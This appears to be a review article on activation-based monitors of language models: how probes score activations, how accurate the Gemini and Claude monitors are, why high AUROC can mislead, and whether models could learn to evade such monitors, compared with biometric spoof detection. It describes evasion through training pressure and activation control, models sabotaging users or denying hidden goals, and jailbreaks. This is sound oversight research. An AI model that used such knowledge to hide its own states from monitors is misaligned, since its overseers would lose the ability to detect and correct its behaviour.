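# Can Trained Models Learn to Evade Activation-Based Monitors of Their Own Cognition?

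## What an activation monitor reads and what evading it would mean

An activation monitor is a detector that reads the numbers a language model computes while it processes text. It raises an alarm when those numbers resemble a pattern that its developers have linked to something worrying, such as deception or a harmful request. Such monitors add little computation because the model has to compute the numbers anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the detector is the only addition, whereas checking every conversation with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost. AI companies already run activation monitors on some of their products.

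The open question is whether a monitor of this kind keeps working once training, or the model itself, changes the activations it reads. Designers of fingerprint and face scanners have long faced a similar problem with fake fingerprints and faces.

### From activations to an alarm

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 numbers. Most monitors read the residual stream, the running list that every layer reads from and adds to.

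People cannot interpret these lists by looking at them, so developers train a classifier to do it. The commonest is the linear probe. Developers collect examples and label them, for instance as honest or deceptive answers. They run each example through the model and record the activation, h, at a chosen layer, often at the last token. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds one weight for each entry in the list, plus a constant b, so that deceptive examples tend to score high and honest ones low. The weights together form a direction, w, and the score is

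s = w·h + b

To compute w·h, multiply each entry of h by the matching entry of w and add up the results. With three entries instead of thousands, an activation of (2, −1, 0.5), weights of (1, 0.5, −2) and a constant of 0.3 give a score of 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8. The monitor raises an alarm when the score is at or above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, this example would raise an alarm.

The formula suggests how a probe can fail, since the score depends only on how far the activation extends along w. Large changes in the activation perpendicular to w leave the score unchanged, while a modest change along w can move the score across the threshold.

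In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) built a probe of this kind for AI agents, models that act through software tools. One agent held a secret, such as an access token, that its operator had told it never to share. A second agent asked for the secret repeatedly, for up to 20 rounds. The probe read the activation at the last token of the first agent's input, before the agent began its reply. Raghav set the threshold so that 5% of the model calls in control runs, where nobody asked for the secret, would exceed it. On test runs with the open model Qwen3-32B, the probe flagged 31 of the 38 calls that gave the secret away.

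Many probes also need a rule for combining scores, because a long conversation yields thousands of activations. Averaging is simple but can dilute the signal from a short harmful passage in a long document. Kramár and colleagues got better results on long inputs with probes that keep the highest scores instead.

### Other kinds of monitor

A non-linear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network, which can pick up combinations of entries that no single direction captures. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to combine activations across many tokens and six layers.

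Sparse autoencoders represent each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary, and a probe can read these features instead of the raw activations. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes on such features rarely beat probes on raw activations, except in conditions such as scarce or noisy labels.

Outlier detectors learn what activations look like on trusted examples and flag anything far from that range, so they need no examples of bad behaviour. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many such detectors on models they had trained to use a faulty shortcut in some contexts. Some detectors distinguished shortcut answers from normal ones very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

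Other tools put activations into words. An activation oracle, described in *Activation Oracles* (2025), is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. In a natural language autoencoder, one network writes a description of an activation, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the descriptions were useful for investigating a model, though some contained false details about the text the model had read.

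### Error rates, base rates and AUROC

The true-positive rate is the share of bad cases that a monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both.

Neither rate tells an operator how many alarms will be real, because that also depends on how common the bad cases are. Take 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are bad, and a monitor with a 90% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate. It catches 90 of the 100 bad conversations. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. In general, if p is the share of bad cases, the share of real alarms is

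p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that predict harmful behaviour, uses the same formula to report results at realistic base rates. For half the alarms in the example to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. Raghav's probe worked under much easier conditions, since about 2% of the scored calls leaked the secret. Even so, only 24% of its alarms were real.

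Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false-positive rate per check becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks, and 64% over twenty. Real checks are not quite independent. The runs in which Raghav's agent kept its secret had a median of 23 scored calls, and 59% of those runs triggered at least one alarm, compared with the 69% expected if the checks were independent. An operator who shut an agent down at the first alarm would stop most of the harmless runs.

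Researchers usually summarise a monitor with a different number, the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is convenient because it requires no threshold, but it can mislead for the same reason. An alarm's usefulness depends on whether bad cases score above the highest-scoring harmless ones, while the AUROC gives every harmless case equal weight. Gao tested a probe that predicted whether an agent would obey hostile instructions hidden in the data it was reading. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed. The sample fell just short of the 40 such tasks that Gao had required in advance, so the zero is less certain than it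 looks, but the gap between how well the probe ranked cases and how few it caught is hard to dismiss.

Setting a strict threshold also takes a lot of harmless data. Gao calculates that developers need at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps the false-positive rate below 5%. The same formula gives about 33,000 cases for the 0.009% rate in the example.

### What "cognition" can mean here

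A probe that separates honest from deceptive answers detects a pattern that accompanies deception, but the model may not use that pattern to produce the deceptive answers.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether a probe that reads a quantity accurately also identifies what the model uses. They trained probes to predict a person's year of birth from Llama-2-7B's activation at the end of the person's name. They then took the activation for someone born in, for example, the 1920s, replaced its component along the probe's direction with the value from someone born in the 1980s, and checked whether the model's own guess at the decade moved. With a probe fitted purely to minimise prediction error, the gap between the model's guess and the new decade was as large as with no intervention. A probe with a penalty on large weights fitted the birth years less closely,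 but intervening along its direction cut the gap roughly in half. The experiment covered only probes that predict a quantity, in one language model, and most safety probes answer a yes-or-no question instead, but it shows that a probe's accuracy is weak evidence of what a network uses.

A probe can also track something other than what its label suggests. Raghav took the calls that had leaked the secret and replayed them with a new rule that allowed sharing, and the probe's typical score did not change. The probe had mostly learned to predict disclosure, whether or not it was allowed. A simple classifier that counted words in the latest message did nearly as well (AUROC 0.96, against 0.98 for the probe), so much of the information was available in the text.

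Sometimes it is impossible to tell from a probe's training examples what its score means. If developers train a "truth" probe only on conversations that call for true answers, the true answer and the answer the task prescribes are identical in every example, and the probe may have learned either. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), two probes were perfect on held-out conversations of this kind but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same set of trials in which the two answers differed.

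The labels themselves depend on deciding what a model "believes". Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, take a practical view: a system has a belief to the extent that assuming the belief helps to predict its behaviour. They warn that this is hard to apply to language models, because a prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change the belief or start a role-play. Hollinsworth and colleagues sidestep intent and look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. They accept any one of three grounds for attributing a belief:

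- the conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a tool call;
- the model states it once the researchers remove a pressure to say otherwise;
- the model did well in training that required it to learn the fact.

"Cognition" here covers only states that researchers can tie to evidence or behaviour, and a monitor reads signals that tend to accompany those states. How easily a model could evade the monitor depends largely on how closely the signals are tied to the states. If a signal is only a by-product of lying, it could disappear while the lying continues unchanged, but if the model needs the signal in order to lie, suppressing it should make lying harder.

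### Evasion, improvement and drift

If a monitor raises far fewer alarms after a round of training, the model may have stopped lying, as its developers wanted. It may instead be evading the monitor, which means that the monitored behaviour, in this case lying, continues but now scores below the alarm threshold. Another possibility is drift, in which an update made for unrelated reasons has moved the signal. Drift can also hide bad behaviour, and it can push harmless cases over the threshold, but it differs from evasion because nothing in the process favoured a lower score.

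A model can evade a monitor in this sense without intending to. Smith and colleagues illustrate the simplest level of deception with the stick insect, whose body fools predators without any planning by the insect. Training that rewards low monitor scores could likewise produce a model that the monitor fails to detect, even if nothing in the model represents the monitor.

Researchers cannot tell these cases apart by counting alarms, so they need a measure of the behaviour that does not depend on the monitor. Cundy and Gleave (2025) built one into the dataset for *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. Each of its roughly 65,000 examples gives the model a set of facts and then a question about them, and an answer counts as deceptive if it directly contradicts those facts. A separate language model judged the answers and agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

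Developers can also compare a frozen probe, left unchanged while the model is trained further, with a refitted probe, trained afresh on the changed model. If the frozen probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, the information is still in the activations but has moved. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found this pattern after ordinary updates: refitted probes recovered most of the lost accuracy. However, refitting requires new labelled examples of the bad behaviour, which are hardest to get from a model that hides it. A successful refit also doesn't show why the signal moved, because evasion, like an ordinary update, can leave a readable trace elsewhere in the activations.

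### How the signal can change

Ordinary updates don't train a model to evade the monitor. The most common is fine-tuning, or training a model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Duan found that fine-tuning often degraded probes that were left unchanged after the update, while compressing a model to save memory usually did them little harm.

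Pressure enters when a monitor helps to grade the model's answers. This often happens in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the answers that score well. If a lie detector influences the score, the model can earn more by becoming honest or by giving dishonest answers that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave observed both outcomes, depending on how they set up the training. Developers commonly add a KL penalty, which subtracts from the score as the model's outputs move away from those of a reference model:

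J = R − β × D

Here R is the reward, D the distance between the two models' output probabilities, and β the strength of the penalty. The penalty acts on outputs, so it constrains the activations only indirectly.

Training can also act on the activations themselves when the monitor's score is part of the training objective. Each training step can then adjust the weights in whatever direction lowers that score. This is more direct pressure than grading only the answers, where training has to find wording that the detector misjudges. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier studies have shown that training can reshape activations so that probes miss what they were built to detect.

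Their own experiments concern activation control, a model's ability to raise or lower a chosen signal in its activations when asked. Most of the 25 open models they tested had some of this ability, and in simple tasks it was sometimes enough to escape a monitor. Activation control requires no change to the model's weights and can come and go within a single conversation, so comparing probes before and after training would not reveal it.

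## How accurate monitors are on models that do not resist them

Measuring how much accuracy monitors lose when models resist them requires a baseline. Two AI companies and several research groups have measured this baseline on models that were not trained or instructed to evade a monitor, although some users in these tests disguised their requests. The results were good enough for both companies to put probes into their products, but the measured accuracy depends heavily on the test cases and on how the researchers set the threshold.

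### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the inputs to Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is hard because defenders and attackers ask similar questions, so the test set included harmless security questions as well as ordinary coding requests. It also included inputs of up to about a million tokens, which the researchers built by surrounding a request with code from public repositories.

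Most of the probes were trained only on short inputs, because training on long ones multiplied the cost by 22. Their accuracy on long inputs then depended heavily on how they combined their scores for individual tokens. The simplest design, a linear probe that averages over all tokens, missed 99% of the attacks in long inputs because averaging dilutes them. A 50-token request in a 900,000-token input, for example, contributes one part in 18,000 to the average. An attention probe still missed 88%.

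A design called MultiMax avoids the dilution by keeping only the highest scores:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the activation at token j after a small neural network has processed it, and each vₕ is a learned list of weights, called a head. The probe takes each head's highest score over all the tokens and adds these up. This can cause false alarms, because among a million harmless tokens, a few are likely to score high by chance. One version caught every attack in the long inputs but also flagged 44% of the harmless ones. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues chose for further work a design that takes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

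| Monitor | Short ordinary requests flagged | Long harmless inputs flagged | Attacks in long inputs missed | Attacks built up over several turns missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Windowed attention probe (chosen) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
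| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The researchers combined all the error rates into one figure, in which a false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The chosen probe had a combined error of 2.64%, compared with 6.18% for the averaged linear probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a classifier. In the results table, Flash also does better than another probe, which scored 2.50%, although Kramár and colleagues write that this probe beats all the language models. The differences between Flash and these two stronger probes are small relative to the margins of error, so it is fair to call them about as accurate. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

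The probe's low cost makes it practical to combine the two monitors in a cascade. The probe has two thresholds. Inputs that score below the lower one pass, those above the upper one raise an alarm, and only those in between go to the language model. When the probe sent about 8% of inputs to Flash, the cascade's error fell below that of either monitor alone. A cheaper setting had slightly lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of its cost.

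These findings shaped the probes that Google had put into user-facing versions of Gemini by January 2026. The chosen probe missed more than 40% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, even though no model had been trained against the probe. Flash missed a fifth of these attacks. The other model rewrote each attack only once, with no feedback from the monitor.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

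Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a similar cascade against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Unlike the Gemini probes, it also monitors the model's reply and can stop it partway through.

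Scoring a reply as it appears creates a training problem. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. If the same opening leads to harm in half the examples, ordinary training pushes the probe to score that opening at 50%. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm, and they gave each position t in an exchange the weight

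wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

where zₜ is the averaged score at that position, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. A low score on a harmless opening then counts for almost nothing, even if the exchange later turns harmful. A high score anywhere in a harmless exchange counts heavily.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people hired to attack the system tried to extract dangerous information. They set every classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It did worse when it read fewer layers or lacked either training change. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the text classifiers did.

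A probe of this kind adds around 377,000 arithmetic operations per token on a mid-sized open model, whereas running even a small language model as a classifier takes about 8 billion. Its mistakes also overlapped less with those of the text classifier than two text classifiers' mistakes overlapped with each other. The final system uses both properties. The probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the text classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

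final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

During a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on for further checking, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The flagged traffic may include real attacks, so at most 0.05% of traffic was flagged by mistake. The system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to check everything with an earlier text classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic had reported for its first system, but two of their intermediate versions, which used more compute than the final one, flagged slightly less traffic, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

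Attackers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the system. They found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Attackers had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation. The rate fell from 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand attempts, but the new rate is uncertain because it is based on one success. Its 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.028, above the old rate. No attack drew detailed answers to all eight questions. These attempts severely tested the system against text that users can write, but did not test what happens if training changes Claude's activations.

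### Detecting falsehoods and sabotage

The Gemini and Claude probes are meant to detect dangerous requests and replies. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to detect when an AI agent sabotages its user, which is closer to monitoring a model's own conduct. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of source, half with a knowing falsehood and half without. About three-quarters came from existing datasets, to which the researchers had added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. Using a strong language model to check the labels, they estimated that 0.74% were wrong. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contained written reasoning, and most of the situations were artificial.

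The researchers trained separate probes for each agent's model and tested them on SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two sets of simulated tasks that were not in the training data. In each task, an agent did a normal job for a user. In some runs, its instructions also gave it a hidden side task the user had not requested. A language model marked the first step that served the side task, and every step from then on counted as a bad case. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The probe then scored the transcript twice, once with the answer "No" and once with "Yes", and the researchers used the difference between the two scores.

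For comparison, language models rated each step for suspicion from the transcript, without seeing the agent's private reasoning. Monitors that also read the reasoning are a separate kind of defence. The table gives the BashArena results for Claude Haiku 5.5 and for a probe that summarises how activations vary together across tokens and layers. "Caught" is the share of bad steps flagged at a 1% false-positive rate.

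| Agent's model | Probe AUROC | Probe caught | Text monitor AUROC | Text monitor caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.980 | 73% | 0.976 | 35% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.972 | 66% | 0.967 | 51% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.991 | 92% | 0.967 | 48% |

On the Qwen agent, the two AUROCs differ by only 0.004, yet the probe caught twice as many bad steps. Probes kept this advantage in most comparisons, but when Kimi K3 was the agent in SHADE-Arena, the text monitor GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of bad steps and the best probe caught 64.5%. Providers' safety filters also hurt some text monitors' results. The researchers scored a refusal to judge a step as the highest level of suspicion, so a monitor that refuses on more than 1% of harmless steps can't meet a 1% false-positive limit.

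Two features of the tests make the figures optimistic. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same harmless steps that they used to measure performance, so the false positive rate is exactly 1% by construction and might be higher on new tasks. The agents also sabotaged their users because they were instructed to, and an agent that formed such a plan by itself might have different activations. Accuracy was far lower on the smallest models, although it was still improving when the training set reached 153,000 examples.

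The same probes could detect some falsehoods that no reader of the text could. The researchers tested them on eight versions of an open model that had been trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. The same denial is a lie from a model with the goal and true from a model without it. On five of the eight, the probes separated lies from true denials with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997, and on the worst the AUROC was 0.63. However, the probes had little advantage on these models over a much simpler measure. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The median AUROC was 0.913 for this measure and 0.908 for the probe.

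### Reworded requests

High scores often come from test cases that resemble the training data. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested how much of the accuracy survives a change of wording. They studied 15 open models and 38 ways of reading harmfulness from activations. One was Latent Guard, a published monitor that compares an activation h with the average activation for harmful requests, μ⁺, and for harmless ones, μ⁻:

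score = average over layers of [cos(h, μ⁺) − cos(h, μ⁻)]

where cos measures how closely two activations point in the same direction.

On new requests from familiar sources, every activation monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998. This test was too easy to be very informative, since a classifier that only weighed words and word pairs reached 0.96 to 0.98. The researchers then collected 2,248 requests with misleading wording. Some were harmful requests written in slang, in technical language or with a persuasive justification. Others were harmless requests with one or two violent-sounding words, or with the elaborate framing typical of jailbreaks.

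Latent Guard's median AUROC fell to 0.62. The word-based classifier scored 0.75 and beat it on every model. Part of the gap came from training data, since the published version of Latent Guard is trained on 200 examples and the word-based classifier had 4,000. Training Latent Guard on the larger set raised its score only to 0.65, while a linear probe trained on the same 4,000 examples scored 0.81. A classifier that used a general-purpose numerical summary of each sentence, with no access to the model's activations, scored 0.79.

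Mishra and colleagues also compared the monitors with the model's own refusals, which every operator already has. On the reworded set, the median model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. The researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag as many harmless requests as the model refused. Latent Guard then caught 23% of the harmful requests and the linear probe 31%, so replacing the refusals with either one would not have caught more harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, a separate language model trained to classify unsafe requests, caught 40%.

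Those results come from activations at the last token of the request. Latent Guard caught 44% when it used the last token before the reply instead. Reading there is a problem because the model has largely settled by then whether to refuse, and the score follows that decision. To show this, Mishra and colleagues compared pairs of models on requests that one refused and the other answered. A score that depended only on the request would rank these requests in the same order for both models, so it could not match both models' decisions. They built a statistic that is zero in that case and positive when each model's score follows its own refusals. On a separate set of prompts, it was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. Using the model's own probability of starting with a refusal as the score gave 0.45.

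A monitor that tracks the refusal decision is weakest when an operator needs it most, because a framing that persuades the model to answer a harmful request also lowers the monitor's score. Some of the apparent gain also arose because the researchers counted refusals by searching each reply for set phrases. A check of 135 replies to harmful requests that the search had counted as answers found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others gave partial or sanitised answers, or refused in different words.

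The activations did contain extra information about harmful requests with a persuasive justification. On these requests, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the sentence-summary classifier's, and the probe did better in all 15 models. But it needed 2,000 labelled examples of each class, and its results still depended on how the harmless requests were worded. With a threshold set on harmless requests that sounded alarming, the probe easily beat the refusals, but at the same threshold it flagged 59% of the harmless requests with jailbreak framing.

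### From a good score to a usable alarm

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. Suppose 6 of 100 harmless cases score above every bad case, and the other 94 score below every bad case. Each bad case outranks 94 of the 100 harmless cases, so the AUROC is 0.94. If the operator can tolerate false alarms on at most 5 of the 100, the threshold must be above the sixth-highest harmless score. Every bad case scores below that threshold, so the monitor catches none of them.

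Gao tested monitors that combined activations with features of the text, and set thresholds intended to limit the false-positive rate to 5%. A monitor for high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of them. A monitor that predicted whether a model would refuse had an AUROC of 0.935 and caught 72% of refusals. The first monitor missed some requests partly because Gao had only 69 harmless cases to set its threshold with and so left a wide safety margin, which resulted in an actual false-positive rate of 0.7%.

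More harmless data would help in such a case, but not with every problem. Bad and harmless cases may overlap at the top of the range, so that no threshold works well. Later harmless cases may also differ from those used to set the threshold. This happened in Gao's test of agents that read hostile instructions hidden in data. Thresholds meant to give false alarms on at most 10% of tasks gave them on 19% to 20%. If the later tasks had been like those used to set the thresholds, a rate of 19% or more would have occurred by chance less than once in 500 tries.

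Developers who choose between monitors by AUROC may even discard the better alarm. In an exploratory run, Gao retrained the refusal monitor to do well only at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. The retraining method is not reliable, however, because at the 5% setting the share caught fell from 72% to 57%.

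### Numerical noise

Scores also change because computers round numbers, even when the model and the wording stay the same. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on the batch size, which is how many requests a server processes together. The number format also affects scores, because shorter formats round more coarsely.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how batch size and number format affect the classifications of 768 probes for three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each probe classified the same examples under different settings. When the probes read the end of the prompt, 0.076% of their classifications changed, or about one in 1,300. When they read the 20th token of the model's reply, 2.8% changed.

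Rounding caused most of the later changes indirectly, by changing the reply. Two possible next words often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny difference can decide between them. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a different batch size changed the reply's first token (a word or word piece) in 2.1% of cases. The 20th token differed between the two runs in 25% of cases. Only about 0.15% of the probe's verdicts changed where the recorded tokens matched, compared with 12.9% where they differed. With 32-bit numbers, varying only the batch size changed none of 201,960 verdicts.

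The verdict changes went in both directions about equally, and the AUROC moved by no more than 0.0005. Most of the changes also didn't show up in overall accuracy, because new errors and new correct verdicts cancelled out. At the 20th token, accuracy shifted by an average of 0.31 percentage points, but the share of verdicts that changed was nine times as large. Khatri's probes classified film reviews and spam, which are easier to separate than honest and deceptive answers, so safety probes may be less stable. Still, as a rough guide, if 2% or 3% of a monitor's verdicts on generated text change between tests before and after training, the server's settings alone could explain the difference.

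### What a sound test reports

The most informative result is the share of bad cases caught at a stated false-positive rate. Developers should set the threshold on separate harmless cases, then report the resulting false-positive rate. If one alarm interrupts a whole conversation or task, they should count false positives per conversation or per task. They also need to repeat the check after a model update, which can shift the scores. Cunningham and colleagues come closest to this, with a fixed refusal rate on public conversations and a further measurement on live traffic. Kramár and colleagues set thresholds on separate data, but they report a weighted error, which makes it harder to tell what share of bad cases a monitor would catch at a particular false-positive rate.

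The test cases need new wording that makes harmful requests sound mild and harmless ones sound alarming, because a monitor can pass either kind alone by flagging more requests overall, or fewer. On matched sets of harmful and harmless requests with the same jailbreak framing, Latent Guard's false negative and false positive rates added up to between 0.78 and 0.96, where random guessing would give 1.

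A text-only baseline shows whether reading activations helps. It should learn from the same examples as the probe and have access to the same part of the conversation. In Gao's tests, adding activations to a simple text classifier raised the share of high-stakes requests caught from 38% to 64%. For agents facing hidden instructions, where the text baseline included forecasts from a larger language model, activations added nothing. Gao also points out that a model computes its activations from the text, so for any one model an ideal reader of the text could in principle do as well as any probe. In practice, a probe can cost less to run or pick up a signal that available text classifiers miss. The clearest exception is a pair of models that give the same denial when only one of them is lying, because the difference is then in the weights and doesn't show in the text.

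## How biometric systems detect faked signals

A biometric system recognises people by their bodies or behaviour, most often by a fingerprint, face, iris or voice. None of these is secret. People leave fingerprints on glasses and post photographs of their faces, so a scanner must check that a sample is genuine as well as whose it is. Biometrics researchers share a vocabulary and a set of tests for this problem, and much of both also applies to activation monitors.

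### From the sensor to the decision

A fingerprint scanner first turns the ridges of a finger into an image. *A Survey on Deep Learning Techniques for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) describes the steps that follow. Software cleans up the image, checks its quality and extracts features. Most commercial systems use minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. A comparator then scores how well these features match the ones the owner registered, and the system accepts the finger if the score reaches a threshold. Face recognition follows the same steps, but a neural network usually turns each face into a list of numbers, and the comparator measures how similar two lists are.

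Nothing in this path checks whether the finger or face is real. A good copy of a fingerprint has ridges in the right places, so it gets a high score. *Liveness Detection and Robustness Against Fraud* (Schuckers, 2025) therefore separates two questions: whether the sample matches the stored reference, and whether it comes from a live person. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Marcel, 2025) cites primary school children in China who showed that a photograph of the owner could open a face-recognition locker.

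Improving the matcher does not solve this problem. In tests that Marcel reports, five face matchers accepted between 87.8% and 99.9% of the fakes, and he concludes that more accurate matchers are more vulnerable. A likely reason is that a matcher improves by learning to ignore differences in lighting, camera and pose, and a good photograph differs from the real face in much the same ways.

Designers therefore add a second classifier that only decides whether the sample is genuine. It can run before the matcher and block suspicious samples, or run alongside it, with a rule that combines the two results. Marcel reports that four face recognition systems accepted between 88.5% and 95.0% of fakes on their own, but only between 2.6% and 5.7% when their scores were combined with those of attack detectors.

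The combined system needs a threshold, and the best one depends on how much weight the operator gives to fakes. Marcel uses the weighted error

FARω = (1 − ω) × FAR + ω × SFAR

where FAR is the share of ordinary strangers that the system accepts, SFAR is the share of fakes that it accepts, and ω is the weight on fakes. Take a system that accepts 0.1% of strangers and 90% of fakes. A designer who ignores fakes (ω = 0) sees an error of 0.1%, but one who gives them a tenth of the weight sees 9.1%.

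### Attacks, impostors and concealers

The usual vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 30107, a standard from two international standards bodies. In its first part, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) defines these terms:

- A presentation attack is a presentation to the sensor with the goal of interfering with the system's operation.
- An attack instrument is the object or body part that the attacker presents. It may be a mask or a fake finger, but also a dead person's finger or a fingerprint that its owner has altered.
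- A bona fide presentation is one without any such goal.

Presentation attack detection automatically separates attacks from bona fide presentations. Liveness detection is only one form of it, because some attack instruments are alive. For example, someone who has altered their own fingerprints would pass any liveness test.

These definitions depend on the person's goal, but a detector measures only the sample. ISO/IEC notes that detection cannot infer intent, and that a system may be unable to tell an attack from an honest user's mistake. Similarly, a low score from an activation monitor doesn't show whether the model was trying to evade it.

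The standard distinguishes two kinds of attacker. An impostor wants the system to match them to someone else, while a concealer wants it not to match them to anyone enrolled. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) gives the examples of a fraudster who gets into another person's bank account and a visitor who tries to enter a casino unrecognised.

A concealer, who only has to stop resembling themselves, has many more ways to succeed than an impostor, who has to resemble one particular person closely enough to reach the matcher's threshold. An impostor also needs the system to accept them, whereas a concealer facing a watch list needs it to find no match, which is the normal result for an innocent visitor too. Part 3 of the standard, which covers testing, therefore defines separate success rates for the two (ISO/IEC, 2023).

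A model that hides a state from its monitor is like a person who conceals their identity from a biometric system. It only has to keep the monitor's score below the threshold for the conversation to look harmless, and it can do this without imitating any other particular state. Unlike the person, the model may evade the monitor without intending to.

The attack detector may still flag a person who wears a mask to avoid being recognized, because the mask itself is suspicious. Most activation monitors have no such second check. Like a biometric matcher, a probe measures how well its input fits a pattern, here the pattern for deception. It does not check whether the activation is otherwise normal. Outlier detectors come closest to doing this, but they have not been reliable so far.

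### Counting errors by type of attack

ISO/IEC defines two error rates for an attack detector, the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER):

APCER = attacks of one type accepted as genuine / all attacks of that type

BPCER = genuine samples rejected as attacks / all genuine samples

BPCER is the false-positive rate when attacks count as positives. APCER is the share of attacks that the detector misses, or 1 minus the true-positive rate, calculated separately for each type of attack. The standard calls these types "species". Fake fingers made from the same material by the same method belong to one species, even if they copy different people's ridges.

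An example shows why the types need separate figures. Suppose a laboratory tests two detectors on ten types of fake, with 100 samples of each. Detector A stops 99 samples of each of the first nine types but only 4 of the tenth. Detector B stops 85 of every type.

| Detector | APCER for each of the first nine types | APCER for the tenth type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 96% | 10.5% |
| B | 15% | 15% | 15% |

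Detector A has the better average, but that figure assumes that attackers use all ten types equally often. If a share q of attacks uses the tenth type, A accepts

q × 96% + (1 − q) × 1%

of them. This is more than B's 15% once q exceeds about 0.15, and an attacker who discovers the weakness can use the tenth type every time. ISO/IEC gives a similar example and adds that the first detector would be better if the operator could prevent attackers from using the type it misses. To summarise results, the standard groups attacks by the skill and resources they require and takes the APCER of the most successful type in each group.

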